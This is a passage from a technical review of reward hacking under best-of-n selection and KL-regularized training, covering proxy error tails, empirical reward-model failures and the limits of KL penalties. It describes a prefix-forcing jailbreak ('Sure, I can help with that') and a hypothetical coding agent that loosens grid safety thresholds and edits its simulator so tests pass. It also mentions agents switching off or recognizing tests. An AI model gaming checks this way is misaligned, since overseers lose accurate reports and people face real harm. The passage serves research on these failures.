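By contrast, the average true reward keeps rising as β falls if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(true/β) · exp(error/β). Because the error is independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true rewards, which is the same as it would be with a perfect proxy. With the variances of 1 and 3 used above, the average true reward is 1/β and the KL divergence is 2/β². Halving β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the average true reward from 1 to 2 and raises the divergence from 2 to 8 nats.

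Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light tails, but exponential tails are a borderline case. If the error has an exponential tail, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite once β is small enough, and there is no optimal policy. Unlimited gains require a tail that falls faster than any exponential. They state this stronger assumption explicitly in their related theorem on threshold selection.

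That theorem concerns an agent that accepts only outputs with a proxy reward above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a much lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the base policy's. This happens because the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and the error. When the sum is very large, the cause is usually an extreme error, so a very high proxy reward is almost no evidence of a high true reward. Quantilizers therefore have the same problem at very small q. Their bound on hidden costs still holds, but their average true reward falls back toward the base policy's.

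For KL-regularized fine-tuning, the theorem shows that bad policies with high proxy rewards exist, but not that training finds them. When rewards are heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β, so the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might still rise.

They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value. A policy can use its KL budget to improve quality or to produce occasional exploits. Making those exploits more extreme takes little extra KL and adds more and more proxy reward. At high proxy rewards, the policy can gain more by giving up quality than by producing exploits less often. They expect true reward to end up near the base policy's, but they support this with a toy model, not a proof.

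### Did reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models from 2023, Starling with 7 billion parameters and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. An outlier made the shape of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

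Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method designed to find attacks on language models. Their best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 points of average reward. Selecting high-scoring ordinary texts would gain far more for the same divergence.

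These tests showed no sign that heavy tails were a practical problem for the two models. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the tests measured the distribution of the proxy reward, not of its error. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, but possible, for the error to be heavy-tailed when the proxy reward is not.

The light tails also make Gao and colleagues' curves harder to explain, because independent, light-tailed error shouldn't cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the error probably depends on the true reward, so that the outputs with the largest errors tend to be bad. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lacked.

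### Best-of-n as an average over quantiles

For best-of-n, a single formula covers all these cases. Let T(u) be the average true reward of base-policy outputs at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n · u^(n−1), as shown earlier, so best-of-n has an average true reward of

V(n) = ∫₀¹ T(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) builds its analysis on this identity and credits the approach to 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues. (This is a different Gui from the BoNBoN author.) In the formula, best-of-n averages the curve T, with more weight near the top as n grows. At n = 64, the top 1% of scores gets 47% of the weight.

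For example, suppose that T(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and that every output above it has a true reward of 0. The base policy averages 0.49, and best-of-n averages

n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1).

True quality peaks at 0.81 with 9 or 10 samples, falls below the base policy's average at 69 samples, and reaches 0.36 at 100. The proxy ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on a standard accuracy test.

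The gain from one more sample shows where such a decline comes from. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It then gains or loses whatever T does between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The current winner is below quantile u with probability uⁿ, and the new draw is above it with probability 1 − u, so

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ · (1 − u) dT(u).

Both factors under the integral are positive, so an extra sample in best-of-n can lower the average true reward only if T falls somewhere.

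The weight uⁿ · (1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so best-of-n is most sensitive to a fall in T near that quantile. A fall around the median matters only when n is small, whereas a fall at the 99th percentile has its greatest effect around n = 99.

Gui and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can't have more turning points than T. If T rises to one peak and then falls, so does V(n), and the best n is the one just before the first extra sample that fails to help. The proof also applies to averages over many prompts, but the average may have several turning points if easy and hard prompts peak at different places.

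### Three kinds of tail

Whether T falls depends on the kind of error. Gui and colleagues assume that true reward is bounded and that the error is independent of it. A very high score must then come from a good output with a large error, or from a worse output with an even larger one. The rarer the larger error is relative to the smaller one, the stronger the evidence that the output is good.

Suppose half the outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The table gives the chance that an output is good, given its proxy reward, for three kinds of error. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails, and they get heavier as its parameter ν decreases.

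| Proxy reward | Gaussian error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | ~100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | ~100% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian error, each further point of error reduces its probability by a larger factor than the last, so an output with an extreme score is almost certainly good. As n grows, best-of-n keeps improving and approaches the best possible true reward, though very slowly.

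With Laplace error, each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so a score of 100 is no better evidence of true quality than a score of 2. As n grows, the true reward from best-of-n levels off between its average and its maximum. The optimal KL-regularized policy approaches the same level as β falls toward the scale of the Laplace distribution, and below that value the policy no longer exists. This is the borderline case in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

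When the error in the proxy score is heavy-tailed, an extreme error is only slightly more likely than one a point larger. The highest scores therefore carry almost no information about true quality, and as n grows, the average true reward of the selected samples returns to the base policy's average. If selection improves true reward at some n, true reward must peak at a finite n and then fall.

When half the outputs are good, the best n for Student-t error is 5 at ν = 1, 11 at ν = 3, and 22 to 24 at ν = 5. Making the error three times as large barely changes these values. The tail of the error distribution determines the n at which true quality peaks, while the size of the error mainly determines how much selection improves quality at that peak.

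Gui and colleagues checked the theory on simulated outputs with uniformly distributed true rewards. They varied the type of error and set the correlation between proxy and true reward at six values from 0.5 to 0.95. In each setting, they ran best-of-n with up to 512 samples on 20,000 sets of outputs. Neither Gaussian nor Laplace error ever produced a decline in true reward. Student-t error with ν of 6 or less produced one at every correlation. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and moved it to a different n, but didn't prevent it.

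The simulations were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they can't show which kind of error real reward models have. They do show that the predicted declines can appear at sample counts people use in practice. The next section covers the tests on real answers.

### When bad outputs have noisier scores

The three regimes describe cases where errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. If errors are larger for bad outputs, even Gaussian error can make selection worse than picking at random.

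Suppose again that half the outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, but the error's standard deviation is now 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. An output with a proxy reward of 2 has a 67% chance of being good. The chance falls to 45% at a proxy reward of 3, 14% at 4, and 1.5% at 5. Good outputs still score higher on average, but most of the highest-scoring outputs are bad because bad outputs' scores vary more.

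Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the error is normal and its standard deviation depends on the true reward, then as n grows, best-of-n converges on whichever true reward has the noisiest scores. An extreme score requires a large error, which lowers the score's log-probability by an amount that grows with the square of the score and is smaller when the standard deviation is larger. A higher true reward raises the log-probability only in proportion to the score, so at high enough scores, differences in noise outweigh differences in true reward.

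They also simulated this case, with noise largest for the worst outputs, and true reward clearly declined after its peak in four of the six settings. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations of the base policy's true reward, which left best-of-n worse than a random choice. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

True quality can still fall after a peak under a KL penalty. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies the odds of a good output by exp(1/β − 1.5/β²). As β decreases, the share of good outputs rises from 50% to a peak of 54% at β = 3, then falls to 38% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 0.5. All the errors in this example are light-tailed, so light tails alone don't prevent the fall.

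Kwa and colleagues use a related counterexample to show why their theorem needs independence. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals true reward outside the range from −1 to 1, and has normal error with a standard deviation of 2 inside it. A proxy reward above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from an output inside that range with a large error than from one whose true reward is above 6. They say that true reward returns to zero as the proxy threshold rises. Its limit should be 1, because with normal error the highest proxy rewards come mostly from the top of the noisy range. True reward still stops growing, even though much better outputs exist.

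This kind of dependence could plausibly explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. A reward model has seen little strange or garbled text, so its scores for such text may be less reliable and more variable. The extremal Goodhart effect that Gao and colleagues describe is similar, but the reward model's errors are systematic because it favours length even where length no longer helps. Neither study of tails tested which of these mechanisms caused the measured decline.

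### Why a rising curve guarantees nothing at larger n

Drawing more samples may be unsafe even if true reward rose at every best-of-n budget a developer tested. The quantile formula implies that small budgets hardly ever reach the extreme top of the ranking, so testing them gives little evidence about true reward there.

Suppose two reward models give the same curve T except in the top fraction δ of scores. Their best-of-n results can differ only when the winner comes from that fraction, so the difference is at most

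(range of true reward) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

If δ is 1 in 100,000, the two models differ by at most 0.1% of the range at n = 100. At n = 1,000,000, almost every winner comes from the top fraction, so one model could return excellent outputs while the other returns disastrous ones.

Gui and colleagues show that for any curve of true quality measured up to n = K, there is another that matches it as closely as we like up to K and then falls back to the level of random choice. Mixing any amount of heavy-tailed error into Gaussian error causes such a fall, and using a smaller amount only delays it. In their simulations with Student-t error (ν = 30), true quality was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory the gains must eventually disappear.

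They suggest examining the tail directly by plotting how quickly high scores become rarer among outputs known to be bad. This can reveal a heavy tail earlier than the average true reward does, but it covers only the scores in the sample, so it can't rule out a defect at higher scores. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula passed its advance test, but applying it to larger n or another reward model is still an extrapolation.

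### When is strong optimization provably catastrophic?

In all these cases, true reward is an average over outputs that the base policy can produce. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a much more capable agent, which knows how its environment works and chooses whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

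One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is an untrained policy, such as a random network controlling a robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective unrelated to what people want, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. An outcome is catastrophic if the average true reward is below some threshold between the rewards of these two baselines.

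One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is left exposed to a major blackout.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

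bits ≥ (1/a) · KL(s‖s₀).

Here s is the required average true reward, and s₀ is roughly what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. The KL term compares two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities s and s₀. The attainability a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

Attainability matters because the designer writes the objective without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If a is one in a million, the proxy's highest-scoring attainable outcome must be safe in each of about a million different situations. With s = 0.5 and s₀ = 0.01, the lower limit is 2.3 million bits. Each human comparison provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. A large company could collect that many, but Marklund and colleagues expect realistic settings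 to require far more information, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Reward models, by contrast, are useful because they generalize from one output to others like it. An extended version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain enormous if whole groups tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, so the theorem shows how catastrophe could be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable with today's reward models.

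The same paper proves that limited optimization of a poor proxy can be valuable, a result called Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximizes expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the harmless baseline, as in KL-regularized fine-tuning. For any limit on the number of bits the designers can provide, there is a proxy within that limit and a penalty strength that together give a higher true reward than the baseline. This requires only that baseline policies sometimes differ in true reward.

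The proof concerns the first small step away from the base policy. As 1/β increases from zero, true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward under that policy. Marklund and colleagues build their proxy by adding independent noise to the true reward, so the covariance is positive and the first small step must raise true reward.

Real proxies have no such guarantee. In the ten-summary example at the start, the covariance is 0.93, and mild optimization raises true reward. If the exploit's true reward were −50 instead of −5, the covariance would be −0.59, and even the weakest optimization would lower true reward. The theorem also doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. Its baseline is harmless because it is incompetent, whereas a pretrained language model already contains a great deal of knowledge.

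## How few samples were enough for bad outputs to win in experiments?

In the worst measured cases, best-of-n performance peaked at two to four samples or was worse than that of a single random draw. But most of the reward models tested showed no reliable decline in accuracy up to the largest n tried.

Most of the evidence comes from five studies published in 2026. Gui and colleagues, whose theory of tails the last section described, used two collections of real answers. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), and four reward models scored them. The second, PPE, is public and has 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five tasks. Thirteen reward models scored these, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

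In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) plotted accuracy against n on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) filtered responses for safety before ranking them. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot arm.

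| Study | Base policy | Scorer | Task | Largest n | n at the peak | Later drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu-3 8B, answer only | MATH-500 | 256 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu-3 8B, question and answer | MATH-500 | 256 | 64 | 0.5, within chance |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 256 | 256 | none |
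| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | four reward models, question and answer | GSM8K | 256 | 12 to 24 | 0.3 to 0.7, within chance |
| Gui and colleagues | four models | Eurus-7B | MBPP+ (code) | 32 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Gui and colleagues | four models | InternLM2-7B | MBPP+ (code) | 32 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OASST | GSM8K | 512 | below 512 | 7.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OASST | MATH-500 | 512 | below 512 | 3.0 |
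| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OASST | BigBench-Hard | 512 | below 512 | 15.6 |
| Lin and Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork 8B | MMLU-Pro | 48 | between 2 and 48 | plotted without a figure |
| Wachi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Beaver 7B, after a safety filter | harmful requests | 256 | no peak reported | unsafe picks rose by 4.3 |
| Wachi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork 8B, after the same filter | harmful requests | 256 | no peak reported | unsafe picks fell by 2.3 |
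| Khattar and colleagues | π0.5 | simulator with errors | 60 robot tasks | 75 | no overall decline | none |
| Khattar and colleagues | π0.5 | simulator with errors | one group of tasks, chosen for its decline | 75 | about 30 | 12 |

Small drops can mislead, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck and the curve will usually seem to fall after it. Gui and colleagues calculate an interval for each drop that accounts for picking the peak from the same data. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 13 of their 16 curves peaked before 256 samples, but only one fell by more than chance could explain.

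### Mistakes that score well

A bad output can win because it is a mistake that the scorer happens to rate highly. It can also win by gaming the scorer, as when a program detects the test inputs and prints the expected results. None of the five studies reports such gaming. Their policies were fixed, and selection only chose among outputs the policies would have produced anyway.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, their reward model ranked a wrong answer to a word problem about laundry first out of 1,000. The answer is long and goes step by step, but it mixes up two of the people and arrives at 50 pounds instead of 100. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the required format ranked 976th out of 1,000.

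High-scoring wrong programs also looked polished. Gui and colleagues compared the highest-scoring wrong programs with the other wrong programs on MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks. The high scorers were about 13% longer and more often contained valid Python, a description of the function and prose around the code. They less often contained examples or test assertions.

But length and polish don't explain every case. In the MATH-500 condition with the reliable decline, the top-scoring 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to give a final answer that a program could extract.

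### How well the scorer ranks answers

In the PPE collection, Gui and colleagues checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer to the same prompt. This happened in six of the 65 pairs of reward model and task. All six were on the coding benchmark MBPP+, so nearly half of the 13 reward models failed on code. None of the 52 pairs on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge or instruction following failed.

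Four of the six reward models did best at n = 1, so any selection made the programs worse. At n = 32, accuracy had fallen by 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. Starling-7B ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 39% of the time, and InternLM2-7B 45% of the time, so selection favored incorrect programs. Even with a 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, which ranked 48% of pairs correctly, accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

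The other two peaked at n = 2. The decline for Eurus-7B was statistically reliable and the one for Skywork-Llama-8B was not.

Every reliable decline in these real data came from a scorer that ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, whereas a scorer with 83% accuracy also failed in the last section's simulations. A standard accuracy test on the right task would have flagged all of the bad scorers, but it would also have raised some false alarms. For example, Tulu-3 8B ranked only 57% of GSM8K pairs correctly when it saw answers without questions, yet its accuracy didn't reliably fall.

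Yu and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy on a reasoning task. When they used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) to choose answers on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at 512 samples. The samples still included plenty of correct answers. A rule that ignored the reward score and chose answers that looked typical got 22.1% with the same number of samples.

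Yu and colleagues think that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model relies on superficial signs of quality. Formatting may also explain part of the drop. The winning laundry answer did not give its final number in the required format, and if the reward model scores such answers higher, measured accuracy could fall even where the reasoning was sound.

Selection can still help after accuracy has peaked. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and Zhang found that accuracy rose and then fell between 2 and 48 samples while the reward kept climbing. They note that two 2025 papers had found the same pattern, one of them *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by Huang and colleagues. In Lin and Zhang's main test, on 210 questions, best-of-64 scored 52.5%, compared with 44.1% for a single answer. The two tests used different sets of questions, so their figures shouldn't be plotted on one curve, but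 a developer who went past the peak here would still have gained about 8 points over using a single answer.

### What the scorer sees

The reliable decline on MATH-500 occurred when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored answers without being given the questions. Gui and colleagues kept the 128,000 answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input.

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top-scoring 1%, compared with the average answer | n at the peak | Drop by n = 256 |
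|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, within chance |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Answer, with a placeholder for the question | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, within chance |
| Answer, with the question from another problem | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, within chance |

Hiding the question can't be the whole reason the peak moves from 64 samples to 4 in the first two rows. In the third row, a placeholder hides the question just as well, but the early peak disappears.

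The two conditions also differed in input format. Reward models are built to score conversations in which a user asks and an assistant answers. In the answer-only condition, the answer took the place of the user's message, a format that was probably rare in Tulu's training data. With the placeholder, the answer stayed in the assistant's turn. Gui and colleagues call this change of role an important confound.

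With the same reward model and the same answers, a developer could safely use dozens of samples or only a few, depending on how the software formatted the reward model's input. Another model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, was much less sensitive to this. Its accuracy was highest at 256 samples with or without the question, and it ranked 81% of pairs correctly with the question and 80% without it.

The position of the peak also indicates how far down the ranking the errors reach. The quantile formula in the last section shows that best-of-n is most sensitive to a fall in quality near the quantile n/(n+1). An exact calculation puts Tulu's two peaks at 3 and 68 samples, or the 75th and 98.6th percentiles of its scores. So without the question, Tulu began to score worse answers higher within the top quarter of its ranking.

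These errors are much more common than the exploits in the earlier formulas. There, an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 100 could put the peak at 5 samples because it was far worse than an ordinary output. When every answer is either right or wrong, no single mistake can do that much damage, so a very early peak requires mistakes to be common among high-scoring answers.

### Which model wrote the answers

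The same reward model can be safe with one base policy and harmful with another. On MBPP+, the four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the candidates, but 12.7 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. By n = 32, accuracy had fallen 1.1 points from its peak for Llama's programs and 17.8 points for Claude's. The other five failing reward models also helped with some of the four base policies and hurt with others.

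Gui and colleagues don't establish why. The peaks of 1 and 2 in the table come from a particular mixture of four models, so a developer who changes the base policy can't assume that the old budget is still safe.

A comparison of two of the studies also suggests this. Both Gui and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested Skywork's 1-billion-parameter reward model on GSM8K. With answers from Qwen2.5-7B, Gui and colleagues found that performance peaked at 12 samples and fell by 0.7 points by 256, a drop small enough to be due to chance. With answers from Llama-3.2-3B, Yu and colleagues found that performance clearly rose and then fell. The different base policies may explain the different results, but Yu and colleagues also went up to 512 samples and used their own prompts.

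None of these experiments measured how often a base policy produces an exploit that outranks every other output, and a rare one would have been hard to detect. If such an exploit made up 1 in 10,000 outputs, best-of-32 would return it 0.3% of the time and best-of-256 2.5% of the time. Gui and colleagues' estimates of the drop at 256 samples are typically uncertain by one or two points. Their null results are good evidence against common ranking errors but provide little evidence about rare exploits.

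The base policies were also small or old by late 2026. They can't show whether a more capable model would produce exploits more often.

### Choosing a cap on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other

Gui and colleagues tested whether a developer could find these failures in advance and limit n accordingly. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, they followed four steps:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, with the same mixture of base policies in each.
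2. On the first half, check whether the four highest-scoring answers are correct less often than average.
3. If so, choose whichever n from 1 to 32 gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep n at 32.
4. Measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

On the six failing pairs, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. Four of those gains remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Averaged over all 65 pairs, the gain was only 0.85 points, because the procedure usually left n unchanged.

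The check in step 2 was also good at identifying where a cap would help. When one half-dataset in which the cap reliably helped was paired at random with one in which it didn't, the check rated the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference within chance. A developer who already measures ranking accuracy on the task would therefore detect little more by adding the new check, though the check is more closely tied to the range of n at which trouble starts.

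Both measures need answers already marked as right or wrong. Gui and colleagues also tried a measure based only on how spread out the highest scores were, but it picked the riskier half-dataset just 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The need for marked answers is an obstacle for open-ended tasks, where marking 32 answers per prompt would be expensive. The cap also gives no assurance beyond n = 32, because the collection has only 32 answers per prompt.

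### Ranking after a safety filter

Filtering out unsafe responses before a reward model ranks the rest doesn't necessarily stop selection from favouring bad outputs. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 harmful requests from three public datasets and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They removed the responses that a safety model, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe, then used a reward model to choose among the rest. A separate classifier was used to check whether the chosen response was unsafe.

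With a single sample, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 samples, 13.4% of the responses chosen using the Beaver reward model were unsafe, compared with 6.8% of those chosen using a Skywork reward model. Both tests used the same responses, filter and classifier, so the reward model caused the whole difference between them.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one safe response passes the filter, but it also gives unsafe responses more chances to outscore the safe ones. With one sample, an unsafe choice always means that no safe response was available. With 256 samples, such cases contributed only 1.6 percentage points to the rate of unsafe choices under either reward model. Cases where an unsafe response outscored a safe one contributed 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork.

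In theory, best-of-256 can make an output up to 256 times as likely, but with Beaver, unsafe choices became only about 1.5 times as common because most unsafe responses didn't rank near the top. In Wachi and colleagues' toy model, where the scores of unsafe responses vary far more than those of safe ones, unsafe choices rose from 2.3% to 99.96% at 8,192 samples.

A different safety filter, ShieldGemma, showed the same pattern with a smaller overall increase. A language model that judged both safety and usefulness also rated Beaver's choices lower as n grew.

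Lin and Zhang's results give some support to the favourable result for Skywork. They used the same reward model without a filter and forced each response to a harmful request to begin with "Sure, I can help with that." This attack succeeded 54.0% of the time with single samples and 34.3% of the time with best-of-64. With a smaller base policy and a weaker reward model, best-of-64 lowered the success rate only from 67.8% to 65.9%.

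### Robot control

Khattar and colleagues had a robot-control model called π0.5 propose up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted where each sequence would lead and scored it for progress and safety. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, then chose again, for up to 40 choices in an episode. As an earlier section explained, repeated selection can multiply the probability of a bad outcome at every choice.

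The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate. In one version, they added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They compared the results with those from an accurate simulator.

Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, more candidates still helped. The robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time without selection and 47.0% with 75 candidates. An accurate simulator would have raised this to 49.8%, so the inaccurate ones gave about half of the possible gain. They reduced safety violations by a smaller share of what was possible, from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate simulator.

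The declines come from tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed more of the effect. In one group, where a simulated human hand was nearby and the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50 episodes) at 30 candidates to 70% (35 of 50) at 75, a difference that could easily be chance. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the simulator misjudged positions, safe completion fell from 5 of 10 episodes to 1. These figures show that a decline is possible, but with so few episodes and such selectively chosen tasks, they are poor estimates of how large or common it is.

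In a more careful test, the researchers held the situations and candidates fixed. They allowed only actions that the inaccurate simulator predicted to be safe, and selected the one with the best predicted progress. The number of chosen actions that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Stricter use of the simulator's safety predictions could not have caught these actions, because it had predicted that all of them were safe.

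They also cite a more severe result by Bakshi and Bose, who planned robot actions with a reward learned from human preferences. True performance fell by up to 76%, and best-of-n could do worse than taking the first action sampled.

### Tests that only pass or fail

Declines with learned scorers go back at least to 2021. Khattar and colleagues cite an early example from Cobbe and colleagues, in which a learned verifier selected solutions to maths problems. They also cite Stroebl and colleagues on choosing programs with unit tests, where wrong programs that pass the tests limit the benefit of more samples.

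A program either passes all the unit tests or doesn't, so unlike reward model scores, test results can't rank the passing programs. Suppose 20% of the programs a model writes are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. If best-of-n picks at random among the passing programs, it returns a correct one 20% of the time at n = 1, 55% at n = 4 and 79% at n = 16. This rate levels off at 80%, the share of passing programs that are correct, and never declines as n grows.

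A peak can still appear if wrong programs do harm and the system returns nothing when every program fails. Suppose a correct program scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no program 0. On half of the tasks, each sample has a 50% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being a wrong program that passes. The model never solves the other half, but each sample has a 2% chance of being a wrong program that passes.

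The average value is then 0.24 at n = 1, peaks at 0.42 at n = 5 and falls to 0.05 at n = 100. Five samples are enough to solve nearly all of the easy tasks, and further samples mostly add wrong programs that pass the tests on the hard ones. A model that sometimes wrote code to recognize the tests would make this worse, because it would raise the 2% figure on the tasks it couldn't solve.

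## Can a policy stay close to the base model by KL and still behave very differently?

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the base policy and still behave very differently. KL measures how improbable a change is under the base policy, not what the change leads to, and one unusual choice early in an output or task can redirect everything that follows.

### How KL adds up over tokens and steps

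Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, its log density ratio is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the new policy's outputs gives

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_t E_π[KL(π(·|h_t) ‖ π₀(·|h_t))],

where h_t is everything that comes before token t. Each term compares how the two policies would continue the same beginning. If they would continue it in the same way, the continuation adds nothing, however odd the beginning was.

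Suppose the base policy starts its answer to a request with "Sure" 1% of the time and otherwise refuses. A policy that always starts with "Sure" and then follows the base policy has a KL divergence from it of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however many tokens follow. Over a 500-token answer this averages 0.009 nats per token, below the 0.01 nats that the legal reasoning model in an earlier section never exceeded. If the policy makes this change on only one prompt in 100, the average divergence across prompts is 0.046 nats per answer.

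A harmless change can produce a large KL divergence from the base policy. If the base policy writes "don't" and "do not" equally often, a policy that always writes "don't" adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, each time the choice comes up. Twenty of these choices add about 13.9 nats without changing the meaning of the text.

The same sum applies to the steps of a task. The environment's responses cancel out of the density ratio because both policies face the same environment, so only the agent's choices contribute to the KL. If a coding agent switches off the tests at a point where the base policy would do so 1% of the time, that choice adds 4.6 nats. The agent can then act exactly as the base policy would with the tests off, which adds nothing more.

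Safety training has often changed models mostly in their first few output tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that most of the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was in these tokens. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. But this protection fails if something makes the response open differently, such as the attack in Lin and Zhang's tests that forced responses to begin with "Sure, I can help with that."

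*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that training mostly changes early token positions because a model that has begun a refusal already tends to finish it, which leaves little to correct later. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a training method for reasoning models that produces high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. A single KL total would not distinguish changes in the opening from changes throughout the response, so it helps to plot KL by token position.

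### A base policy that only predicts a trusted person

A KL limit is reassuring only if the base policy itself avoids the behaviour people want to prevent. Language models learn by predicting human text, so the base policy at best approximates people whose behaviour the designers trust. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal predictor is a poor base policy for a KL limit on a capable agent.

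Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The person's KL divergence from the predictor is 0.01 nats, so the predictor does very well on the usual training objective. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the predictor and an infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem makes this worse for unfamiliar situations. It has three assumptions:

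1. The predictor is a Bayesian mixture of all computable models of behaviour. Each model's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its program, so simple models start with more weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction.
2. Trusted people choose the first actions, and the predictor updates on them. An agent then takes over and tries to maximize a utility function, such as its total reward.
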